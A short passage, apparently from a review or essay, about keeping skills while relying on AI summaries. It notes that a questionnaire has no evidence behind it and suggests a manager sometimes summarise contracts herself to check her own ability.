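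Alam offers a free online questionnaire for reflecting on such habits, but presents no evidence that it measures them reliably. The manager could learn more by doing some of the work herself. Once a month, she could read a short contract and write down its main terms before opening the AI's summary. This would keep her in practice and show her whether the task had become harder for her. How often people need to do this to keep a skill is an open question.
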